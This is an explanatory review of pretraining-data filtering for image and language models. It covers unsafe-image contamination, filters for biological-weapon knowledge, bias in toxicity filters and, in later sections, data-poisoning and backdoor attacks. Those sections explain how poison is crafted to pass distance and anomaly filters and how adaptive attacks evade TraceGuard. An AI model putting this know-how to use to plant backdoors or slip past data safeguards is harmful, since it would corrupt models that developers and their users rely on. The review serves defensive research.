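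*mOSCAR* (2024) describes a multilingual collection of web documents with images, filtered using several detectors for sexual content. Its developers judged 63.4% of a sample of 1,000 removed images to be unsafe, and found no unsafe images among 1,000 that remained. That result is consistent with up to 0.3% of the remaining images being unsafe.

They also ran the non-profit Thorn's proprietary classifier for child abuse images and deleted every document with a flagged image. This removed 0.07% of the images, about 1,800 times the share that LAION removed through hash matching. Some of the difference comes from harmless images in the same documents. The rest could be abuse that hash lists miss or false alarms by the classifier. Only organisations legally allowed to view such images could find out which.

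### How much incomplete filtering helps

*No Safe Dose* tested how the unsafe images that filters miss could affect a model. It trained the same image generator on sets of about 8 million images, each with a different share of unsafe ones. Each trained model then received 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images, and an automatic classifier judged the results.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
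|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filters with moderate recall may achieve little on a heavily contaminated dataset, because the first unsafe images removed make the least difference. When 9.6% of the images in a dataset are unsafe, removing half of the unsafe images reduces unsafe output by less than one percentage point. Removing nearly nine tenths reduces it by almost six points, and removing the rest reduces it by another four.

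The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of 7.94 million and 26.2% in a dataset of one million. This is a problem for filters with a lift close to 1. In the DataComp audit, similarity filtering removed three quarters of the pairs from unsafe websites, but their share of the dataset fell only from 1.03% to 0.87% because the filter also removed most of the other pairs. If the results of *No Safe Dose* carry over, this change would barely affect the model.

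After the team removed every flagged image, the model still produced considerable unsafe output. The team first suspected that its classifier had missed some unsafe images, so it discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged. Unsafe output fell only to 13.6%, probably because the model can combine elements of harmless images into a harmful one. With harmless prompts, only about 1% of generated images were unsafe, whatever the training data.

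The result also depended on the kind of harm. Nudity and sexual content in the output rose most consistently with contamination, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with it. Filtering out hateful images might therefore improve a generator's safety less than filtering out pornography.

Most of these experiments used synthetic training images. When the team trained a model on 1.5 million real web images that the classifier considered safe, 23.1% of its output was unsafe. They did not train models on sets of real images with different shares of unsafe content, so it is unknown how much filtering a dataset like LAION would help. The benefit can also shrink after pretraining. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised its unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3% and reduced its advantage over the most contaminated model from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage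 points.

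## Labelled classifiers as the standard of comparison

A label-free score is worth using for safety only if it finds harmful data that a classifier trained on labelled examples would miss, or finds the same data with much less money and effort. *Deep Ignorance* describes in unusual detail what a labelled filter requires and achieves.

### A filter for biological threats

The team wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They took their examples from WMDP, a public set of scientific papers and multiple-choice questions that experts compiled as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. WMDP includes 24,453 papers on threat-related biology and 66,360 on general biology.

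The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extracted candidate terms from 15,231 of the threat-related papers. The team dropped any term that had less than 40% of its occurrences in these papers. A document that contains at least two listed terms goes to a second stage, and the other 91.58% of the pretraining documents go straight into the corpus.

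In the second stage, ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, scores the selected documents. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled texts, including the papers, versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that Llama had labelled. It scores long documents in chunks, and the filter discards the whole document if any chunk's score exceeds the threshold, so it can discard a textbook chapter because of one paragraph on virus engineering. Filtering by token, as the IF-GUIDE team did with toxic passages, would remove only that paragraph, but it would not prevent all losses of useful knowledge. Stranisci and colleagues cite Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) for the point that removing medical text would weaken a model's medical ability.

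The amount removed varies with the settings. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document with two listed terms, which removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing data, a smaller set of selected text used at the end of training. Adding the classifier with a very low threshold of 0.0105 reduces the share of annealing data removed to 4.96%. A threshold of 0.5 removes only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing data, but the main experiments did not test a model trained on data filtered at that threshold.

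Building and running the two-stage filter took 0.83% of the compute needed to train one model. Labelling and rewriting documents with Llama accounted for two thirds of this, and running the classifier over the corpus took only about 0.25% of the training compute. The human work of creating the WMDP datasets and questions had cost more than $200,000, compared with $476,000 for all the project's pretraining runs. WMDP also covers subjects other than biology, so only part of its cost belongs to this filter. Still, a label-free score could save far more here on expert labour than on compute.

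### Effects on the trained models

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens with different filters. The table shows accuracy in percent. The two biology tests use WMDP questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects.

| Filter | Biology, choices shown | Biology, choices hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
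| Term list only | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Term list for pretraining, both stages for annealing | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 |

Filtering reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing when the model could not see the answer choices, and removed 42% to 50% of the model's advantage over guessing when it could. Some of the remaining advantage may come from clues in the wording, even though the team had already dropped the 32% of questions that three other models answered correctly from the choices alone. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

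To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, the team trained the models on the threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing defences added after pretraining. One of those defences, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

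The attack still took little compute, about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The team expects that collecting suitable training documents would be harder for an attacker than paying for the compute. Filtering also gave no protection when the prompt contained the necessary information. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well.

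### Anthropic's comparison of filters

In a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic compared several filters before pretraining (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). It scored most of them by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Filter | How it identifies harmful text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
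| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, applies written rules | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A much smaller model learns from labelled documents | 0.94 |
| Holdout Loss | A model specialised in weapons text predicts the document much better than a general model | Below 0.94 |
| FastText | A simple classifier uses single words and word pairs | Below 0.94 |
| Name matching | A search counts listed names associated with weapons | Not scored |

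Holdout Loss, the loss-based filter in this comparison, works like the two-model score for adult text and needs a sample of harmful documents. The team made one version of the specialised model by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents and another by putting such documents in a model's prompt. Both versions ranked below the fine-tuned classifier, although they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so needed far more compute per document.

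This ranking comes entirely from synthetic text. The harmless documents were Claude's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude that does not refuse. Scores on these documents were a poor guide to results on real pretraining data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompted classifier, was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team filtered the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and tried adding the prompted one as a second step. Although the prompted classifier had the highest F1 on the synthetic text, the model trained after this two-step filtering did slightly better on the weapons test than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They did not pretrain a model on data filtered by loss, so Holdout Loss could do better or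 worse on real text than its rank implies.

The fine-tuned classifier alone worked best. With it, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points, which is the 33% reduction that the team reports. Each accuracy has a stated error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be a few percentage points higher or lower. Performance on general knowledge, prose, code and natural science did not fall significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

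The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the model's advantage on the full set of WMDP biology questions, by the same calculation. The two experiments used different models, subjects and data, so these results don't show which filter was better. Neither result measures recall, because filtering can miss many relevant documents and still lower a test score, while a few remaining documents may be enough for a model to learn a particular fact.

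### Quality and toxicity filters

Older filters targeted broad properties of text, such as quality and toxicity, rather than the narrow bodies of knowledge that weapons filters target. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters to measure the effects of such filtering choices. Their quality filter was a classifier that compared each document with Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Their toxicity filter was Perspective, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on human ratings of online comments.

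Quality filtering improved performance on question-answering tests even though it left less training data. Discarding the lowest-quality 9% of C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, raised the average result by 2.5%. Toxicity filtering mostly lowered performance. Discarding the most toxic 14% reduced the average by 1.2%, and discarding 39% reduced it by 2.7%.

Toxicity filtering also made models produce less toxic text, but it made them worse at recognising it. Quality filtering increased both production and recognition, perhaps partly because toxic documents had above-average quality scores. Books, for example, contained well-edited prose along with profanity and sexual content. Models recognised toxic text best when an inverse filter had removed the least toxic documents from their training data.

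Later work supports the finding that quality filters do not remove toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention people, using word lists and toxicity classifiers to identify harmful sentences. A filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only 9.5% of the harmful ones, a lift of 0.63. (A figure in their text implies 6.5%, which would reduce the lift to 0.43.) A filter based on web pages popular on Reddit removed 45% of all sentences and 30.7% of the harmful ones, a lift of 0.68.

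Filtering now looks less likely to harm a model's other abilities than it did in 2023. Longpre and colleagues found that their toxicity filter hurt question answering that year, but noted that the smaller dataset alone might explain the loss. The later weapons experiments trained filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of data and found little or no loss of general ability. But they removed much narrower categories of text, so they do not show how much of the 2023 loss came from the smaller dataset.

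The evidence on filtering toxic content is still unfavourable. *Deep Ignorance* tested other researchers' models, which were pretrained on data filtered for harmful and toxic content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of harmful answers could still make them misbehave. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special knowledge. If so, a label-free score with high recall for abusive language might still do little to make a model safer.

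### What developers use and whose text they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. Some developers used only trusted sources or seeded their collections with recommended pages. Others used quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists or lists of blocked web addresses, while some involved people directly or referred to an internal safety policy. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy. Developers also disclosed less over time as they put more emphasis on safety measures applied after pretraining.

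*Deep Ignorance* notes that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data in 2025, but none explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* is much more specific about sorting web pages by subject. Its developers trained three small classifiers to find mathematics, code and science, then improved them using pages on which the classifiers disagreed with a larger judge model. They also found that standard rule-based quality filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in their technical web data. If other developers relax those rules to keep technical text, they may also let in more dangerous knowledge and will depend more on filters designed to find it.

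Filters for harmful language remove mentions of some people more than others. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, a word list that mainly targets sexual content removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. All five word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at the highest rate. Among Western women, they most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, so part of the difference comes from the filters removing the kind of content they target.

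The classifier Profanity-check, which the developers of The Pile used, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that a FastText toxicity classifier flagged. Developers who use one will therefore remove largely different text than developers who use the other, even if both call it toxicity filtering.

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues found a similar pattern for transgender people. The sexual word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are high partly because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged fewer sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%), because it contained no terms aimed at transgender people. It would also miss abuse that used those terms.

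The audit also covered three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers, though a developer might also use one to judge pretraining text. In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. The guardrails covered more kinds of harm than the filters. Of the sentences that passed all four filters but that Llama-Guard flagged as unsafe, 69% concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was designed to detect.

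### The methods compared

The table lists these filters alongside the scores from earlier sections. Percentages in brackets show how much of the data each method discarded to reach the stated recall. Researchers measured recall on different collections and with different definitions of harm, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Human input | Compute per document | Harm covered | Measured recall |
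|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype distance | None | One embedding and a comparison with cluster centres | Harm that happens to be repetitive or unusual | None |
| High perplexity under a Wikipedia model | Choice of Wikipedia | Table lookups | Mainly sexual websites | 90% of pages with ten or more sexual terms; 36% of pages flagged for hate by Delimit (33%) |
| Low perplexity under an adult-text model | List of adult websites | Table lookups | Sexual pages like those in the sample | 13% of labelled adult pages (1%) |
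| Influence on toxic output | Queries chosen by a toxicity classifier | Gradient calculation | Toxic language | None |
| Image-text similarity | Captions people had already written | One pass of an image-text model | Images with poorly matching captions | 75% of pairs from unsafe websites (70%) |
| Holdout Loss | Sample of harmful documents | Passes of two large models | Harms in the sample | None on web text |
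| List of technical terms | Papers chosen by experts | Word search | Biological threats | 98% of papers and rewritten papers (8.4% of the pretraining corpus) |
| Small trained classifier | Labelled documents | One pass of a small model | Harms in the labels | None on web text |
| Large model with written rules | Definitions, a prompt and some expert checks | One pass of a large model | Harms the rules describe | 79% of toxic web pages, for the GPT-4 prompt |

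The term list is hard for the label-free scores to beat because searching for words takes almost no compute. But experts must first choose the papers, and each harm needs its own list.

The evidence for the labelled filters has a serious gap. The 98% recall comes from a test on held-out papers and machine-rewritten versions of them. A second test set added real web pages, but the team took these from documents the term list had already selected, so the list was certain to find every relevant one. A page that explained the same laboratory methods in everyday language might contain fewer than two listed terms, and no test shows how often this happens.

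### Using a cheap score to choose what a classifier reads

A developer can combine a label-free score with a classifier by letting the score choose which documents the classifier reads. Low precision then matters less, because the classifier can return harmless documents to the corpus. But a harmful document that the score fails to select never reaches the classifier. If the score selects a share r₁ of the harmful documents, and the classifier recognises a share r₂ of those it reads, then

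overall recall = r₁ × r₂

If the score costs c₁ per document, the classifier costs c₂, and the score selects a share f of the corpus, then

average compute per document = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose a corpus contains a million harmful documents, and the classifier recognises 90% of the harmful documents it reads. A first stage with the term list's 98% recall misses 20,000 of them and the classifier misses another 98,000, so overall recall is 88%. If the first stage is the Wikipedia perplexity score, with its 36% recall for pages that Delimit flags, it misses 640,000 and overall recall falls to 32%. Even a perfect classifier could raise that to just 36%. For pages with many sexual terms, the perplexity score would give an overall recall of 81%.

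A good first stage also reduces false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and is run on the whole corpus, it discards about 10 million harmless documents and 900,000 harmful ones, so its precision is 8%. If a term list first selects 8.42% of the corpus, the classifier discards about 832,000 harmless documents and 882,000 harmful ones, and precision rises to 51%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the list selects the harmless biology papers that the classifier is most likely to wrongly flag.

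The classifier determines whether the saving in compute justifies the lost recall. In *Deep Ignorance*, running ModernBERT on the selected pretraining documents took 0.22% of the training compute. Running it on all of them would have taken about 2.6%, assuming the selected documents were typical in length. The percentage would be lower for a larger model trained on the same data. A developer using such a small classifier has little reason to accept a first stage that misses most of the harmful documents.

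The first stage is much harder to do without when the judge is large. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 2.5 times the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model to read the same corpus. Reading 8.42% of it would take about 21% of the training compute, which is still a lot. A label-free score could help if it had high recall, but a score with a lift of 1.08, like Wikipedia perplexity for Delimit's flags, would have to select 88% of the corpus to pass on 95% of the harmful documents.

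Developers can estimate what a first stage misses by labelling a random sample of the documents it did not select. In *Deep Ignorance*, Llama labelled about 11% of a sample of 75,000 web pages that the term list had selected as relevant to biological threats. If that sample was representative, the relevant pages the list found made up about 0.96% of the corpus. A random sample of 10,000 unselected pages would then contain about 2 relevant ones if the list's recall were 98%, and about 26 if it were 80%. Labelling those 10,000 pages with Llama would cost much less than labelling the 75,000 did, but an expert would have to check the pages it marked, because even a 0.5% false-alarm rate would add about 50 harmless pages to the few relevant ones.

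## Anomaly scores against an attacker who knows them

Labelling a random sample of the documents a filter kept gives an estimate of how much harmful material it missed in one crawl. That estimate becomes unreliable once people tailor what they publish to the filter. They can often find out how it works, because the developers of CCNet, LAION and DataComp published descriptions of their scores, and LAION also published its cut-offs. An adaptive attacker knows the scoring rule and prepares data to pass or exploit it.

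### Three aims

Some attackers want ordinary harmful content to stay in the corpus. For example, an extremist group may want models to learn from its essays. It succeeds if the essays pass the filter with their message intact, regardless of how they then affect the model. If the filter scores text by its perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, the group may not need to change the essays, because fluent extremist prose can score like any other prose.

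Other attackers poison the training data. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2021) distinguishes attacks on availability, which make a model worse in general, from attacks on integrity, which leave it working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. Developers can detect a loss of availability by measuring performance, and can then adjust their training, but they get no such warning of an integrity attack. An integrity attack that takes effect only when the input contains a particular pattern, such as a sticker in an image or a rare word in a text, is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger.

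Attackers may also try to get innocent content removed, such as the writing of a minority or a political rival. Flooding the corpus with documents that pass the filter achieves little. If a filter discards the worst-scoring fifth of a million documents and an attacker adds 30,000 that all pass, the filter discards 206,000 instead of 200,000. The attacker has removed 6,000 innocent documents without choosing which. Corrupting the score would be more selective. The adult-content score in OSCAR depends on pages from blocklisted websites. If someone copied a community's writing onto enough of those sites, the model might learn to flag the community's own pages.

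### The attacker's problem

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, stated the poisoning problem formally. Let D be the clean data and P the planted examples, limited to a fraction ε of the clean data. The score s depends on quantities β that the developer computes from the dataset, such as the position of a centre, and the filter discards everything that scores τ or more. The attacker's problem is then

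choose P to maximise harm(θ)

subject to |P| = ε × |D| and s_β(z) < τ for every z in P

where the developer computes β from D and P together, and θ is the model trained on what the filter keeps. Koh and colleagues measured harm as the share of test examples that the model gets wrong. The other two aims need a different first line. Someone who wants harmful content kept maximises the number of harmful documents that pass, and someone who wants innocent content removed maximises the number of chosen documents whose scores rise above τ.

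An attacker who knows a fixed τ can easily satisfy the constraint. The developer sets τ so that most clean data pass, so the filter must accept examples at least as varied as those data. The attacker can score candidates before publishing them and drop any that fail. As Geiping and colleagues point out, an attacker can also use any anomaly measure that a developer filters with to make poison that looks normal by that measure. The filter is safe only if no permitted set of accepted examples does harm, and this isn't guaranteed if the score measures how typical an example is while harm depends on something else.

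### A typical distance in an unusual direction

A simple geometric example shows how much freedom a distance score can leave an attacker. Suppose each clean example is a point with d coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a point from the mean is the sum of its d squared coordinates. This sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so the distance is usually close to √d. With d = 10,000, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 141, and nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the mean.

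In any single direction, however, clean points have a standard deviation of only 1. A planted point can lie 100 from the mean along one direction. Its distance is typical, although no clean point comes anywhere near it in that direction. If a fraction e of all points lie together at this spot, they move the mean by

shift = e × √d

With e = 3% and d = 10,000, the shift is 0.03 × 100 = 3 standard deviations. The planted points are then only 97 standard deviations from the new mean, so a filter that discards the farthest points keeps them all.

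A shift of this size can greatly increase a classifier's error rate. If a classifier assigns each point to the nearer of two class means, and the true means are 6 apart, the boundary lies 3 from each and the classifier gets 0.13% of each class wrong. If poison moves one estimated mean 3 further from the other, the boundary moves by 1.5 and the error rate for that class rises to 6.7%.

Scoring points by their distance to their nearest neighbours makes the poison look even more normal, because the planted points have neighbours at distance zero, while two clean points are typically √(2d), or about 141, apart. Deduplication would remove identical points, but points can share a direction without being near-copies. Planted points with a pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.5, far below the thresholds used for semantic deduplication, still move the mean by about 2.1.

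The poison lies about 100 standard deviations out along the line between the two class means, so measuring distance only along that line would expose it. The developer can find the line by using the class labels. A developer with an unlabelled web corpus has thousands of directions to choose from and no classes to help predict which one an attacker would use.

Even the plain distance filter limits how far each planted point can shift the mean. Without a filter, one point among 10,000 could lie 30,000 from the mean and shift it by 3. With the filter, the attacker needs about 300 points to get the same effect. This matters most when planting data is difficult or expensive.

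The danger is smaller for many real embeddings than in the example. With 768 coordinates, 3% poison shifts the mean by only 0.83 standard deviations. Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, so the shift could be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

### Experiments with small classifiers

Koh and colleagues tested whether attackers could exploit this freedom on real data. They trained linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of an example's features and use the sum's sign to choose between two classes. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The developer then discarded the 5% of each class with the most anomalous scores and trained on the rest.

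They tried five scores, one at a time. The first was an example's distance from the centre of its class, which resembles prototype distance but uses labels. The second measured distance only along the line between the two class centres. The third was the example's loss under a model trained on all the data, and the fourth was the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The fifth measured how much of an example lies outside the main directions in which the dataset varies.

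None of the existing attacks the researchers tried could get past these filters, because the attacks' designers had mostly not considered defences. The researchers therefore developed three attacks designed to raise test error while passing all five filters. The table gives the trained classifier's error with the filter that worked best against the attack.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
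|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Tell handwritten 1s from 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish in photographs | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | Recognise spam emails | 4,137 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | Tell positive from negative film reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29% |

On the Enron data, about 124 planted emails multiplied the error by eight. The fastest of the three attack methods took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poison that raised the error to 17%.

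The filter on distance to the class centre was essential, because without some limit on distance an attacker can change the classifier almost arbitrarily. Filtering by distance along the line between the centres reduced the error by a few more percentage points. Without this second filter, 1% poison could raise the error on MNIST-1-7 to 4%. The filters based on nearest neighbours and on the main directions of variation added nothing. Both depend heavily on small groups of points, so planted examples that resemble one another make each other look normal.

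The MNIST-1-7 result shows that a filter can sometimes succeed even against an attacker who knows it. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Steinhardt and others that no attack with a small share of poison can do much damage on that dataset when both centre-based filters are in place. The two digits are easy to separate, which may leave little room for poison that is both effective and close to its class. The guarantee does not hold when the attacker controls much more data. With 30% poison, Steinhardt and others raised the error on MNIST-1-7 by 39 percentage points, partly by moving the class centres and so corrupting the filter.

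These experiments don't show how a large model would behave. The classifiers were linear, and the attacker knew the test set, the clean training data and the training method. The attacker also chose the planted examples' labels, which have no equivalent in unlabelled web text. The emails and reviews were represented as word counts, and some planted examples might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a human reader might have spotted them. But the logic of the attack doesn't depend on these details. Filtering by typicality relies on poison having to look unusual to have an effect, and on three of the four datasets it didn't have to.

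### Keeping the examples that a model finds uncertain

Later defences use signs of poisoning that may be harder to hide. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) relies on the observation that image classifiers learn backdoors quickly. A trigger is a simple, repeated clue to the attacker's chosen class, so the model becomes confident about the poisoned images sooner than about many clean ones.

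Entropy measures this uncertainty. If a model gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p_c × log p_c

With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. The method computes the entropy of every training image after each pass through the data, rescales the values to the range 0 to 1, and averages them over 40 passes. It then trains a new model on only the images with the highest averages.

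Averaging entropy over several passes is necessary because the difference in entropy between clean and poisoned images shrinks as training continues. Suppose a clean image has rescaled entropies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 in three passes, and a poisoned image has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropies are the same in the last pass, but their averages are 0.53 and 0.20. After each pass, the method also makes the model's predictions less confident on images where they are already uncertain, which widens the gap.

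Zhao and Wressnegger tested eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them with 5% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 95% to 100% of attempts. With the defence, they succeeded on 1.8% on average, and accuracy on ordinary images was unchanged at 94.4%. Selecting the images and training the new model took about as long as ordinary training. Each of the five earlier defences in the comparison left at least one of the eight attacks with a success rate above 50%.

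The method is a wasteful filter, since most of the images it discarded were clean. It kept only about 55% of CIFAR-10. Against one attack, it kept 33% of a traffic-sign dataset and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Accuracy barely fell because the remaining images were the more informative ones, much as pruning by prototype distance keeps the hard examples.

The type of difficulty matters, though, because poison can be unusual in an embedding and still easy for the classifier to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried a geometric rule that selects examples to cover the whole embedding space, and it tended to include poisoned images. A developer who keeps every unusual example for variety may therefore keep the poison too.

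The most resistant attack was Adaptive Blend, which was designed to evade an earlier type of detector by making the model's internal representations of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. After filtering, roughly 150 of the original 2,500 poisoned images remained, making up 0.54% of the images kept. The backdoor still worked on 5.7% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 7.9% on the traffic signs. Two backdoors in a sentiment classifier for film reviews had similar success rates after filtering, at 4.9% and 12.7%.

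An attacker who knows about cumulative entropy would want poison that the model stays uncertain about, and Zhao and Wressnegger built four such attacks. But poison that a model learns slowly may also implant a weaker backdoor. Their tests with only 1% of the images poisoned illustrate part of this tradeoff. The model learned the backdoor more slowly and the filter was slightly more likely to miss poisoned images, but the attacks still failed on more than 95% of attempts. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that the method has no theoretical basis yet, so there is no proof that this tradeoff always protects the developer.

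The method also needs class labels, because it measures the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. Nobody has to label images as poisoned or clean, but a developer with billions of web pages usually has no class labels to train on.

### Agreement across several features

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for image-text pairs that needs no class labels. It uses embeddings from a fixed, publicly available version of CLIP, so the developer can filter the corpus before training anything on it. The filter looks for properties that the attack depends on. A small number of planted pairs can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, often and strongly enough. The attacker can hide incidental oddities without weakening the attack, but removing this shared push would make it fail.

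The developer can't measure the push directly without knowing which pairs are poisoned, so TraceGuard uses six indirect signs. One is the average similarity between an image's caption and the captions of the ten most similar images. A photograph of a boat captioned "red bus" would get a low value, because similar photographs have captions about boats. Another does the same starting from similar captions. Two more compare an example's neighbours among images with its neighbours among captions. The last two measure how often a phrase recurs in the corpus and how much better a caption fits once that phrase is deleted.

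TraceGuard combines these signs into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10%. To decide how much to discard, it tries different fractions p of the corpus, taken from the top of one of the rankings. For each fraction it computes the contrast c, which is the average count inside the selection minus the average count outside it. It chooses the fraction with the highest value of

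p × (c − 2)

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pairs and 50 of them are poisoned.

| Fraction selected | Average count inside | Average count outside | Contrast | p × (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4 | 0.42 | 3.98 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 0.29 | 4.11 | 0.105 |
| 10% | 2.95 | 0.23 | 2.72 | 0.072 |

In this invented case, the rule selects 5%, the same as the share of poison, even though it wasn't given that share. A further step can replace this selection with a more precise one, such as all pairs containing a phrase that is common among the suspects but rare elsewhere.

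Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, though the loss of clean pairs ranged from none to 16.2%. In 13 of the 19, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on models trained on the filtered data. Li and colleagues also tested filtering by CLIP similarity, the method used for LAION and DataComp, with a cut-off that discarded about 5% of clean pairs. It removed only 36.5% of the poisoned pairs on average, ranging from all of them in one attack to none in two others.

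High recall did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison planted by the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% afterwards. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all of it left 1.6%, so the missed pairs were enough to sustain the backdoor. Recall and lift can therefore be misleading measures of safety against poison, and a developer has to know how many planted examples an attack needs.

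Li and colleagues also gave attackers complete knowledge of TraceGuard. The results support their reasoning for one attack and contradict it for another. For BadCLIP++, changing both images and captions reduced TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but it also made the poison much weaker. Even without any filter, the attack's success rate fell from 87.4% to 8.1%. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, the attacker reduced recall to 12.7% and kept some of the effect, raising the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. An attacker can therefore sometimes hide the signs that TraceGuard measures without losing the shared push they are meant to reveal.

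A more basic limitation is that TraceGuard can miss poison when there is little of it. It missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5%. Five percent of a dataset the size of LAION-5B would be about 290 million pairs, far more than most attackers could plant. TraceGuard looks most useful for a developer training on a small collection from a few outside suppliers, who could more plausibly face such a high rate.

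The method also discards data when there is no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from clean single-source corpora and 20% from a clean corpus of mixed sources. Ordinary captions repeat phrases and describe images loosely, so several signs can flag the same innocent pair. The method cannot identify a corpus as clean, because it selects the smallest fraction it tried even when no selection stands out. An attacker might get innocent content removed by surrounding it with pairs that repeat its phrases in unrelated contexts, though Li and colleagues designed their adaptive attacks to evade detection instead.

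The reasoning behind TraceGuard also does not extend to ordinary harmful content. Planted pairs have to act together to create a backdoor, which can leave traces in the corpus, but a single abusive image is harmful on its own.

### Secret, random and combined scores

Developers could keep their scores secret. Geiping and colleagues note that hiding parts of the training procedure from the attacker can only improve a defence, but experiments by Koh and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on the score. When the developer trained the classifier with a different algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the attacks stayed effective against four of the five filters. Only the filter based on training loss then reduced the damage substantially. Loss depends on the model, so the attacker has to predict the model correctly, whereas distance to a class centre depends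 only on the data.

Attackers can respond by leaving a margin for error, and Koh and colleagues suggest choosing poison with a lower loss than the filter requires. Keeping the choice of filter secret may not help the developer much either, since each of Koh and colleagues' attacks could pass all five filters. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's embedding model can try several public ones, and only a few are popular.

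Publishing the dataset weakens secrecy further because it reveals which pages passed the filter. Someone who posts a thousand varied pages before a crawl and later finds 400 of them in the dataset learns something about the cut-off. Developers can avoid this by keeping their data private, but that also prevents outside audits like those that found abuse images in LAION-5B.

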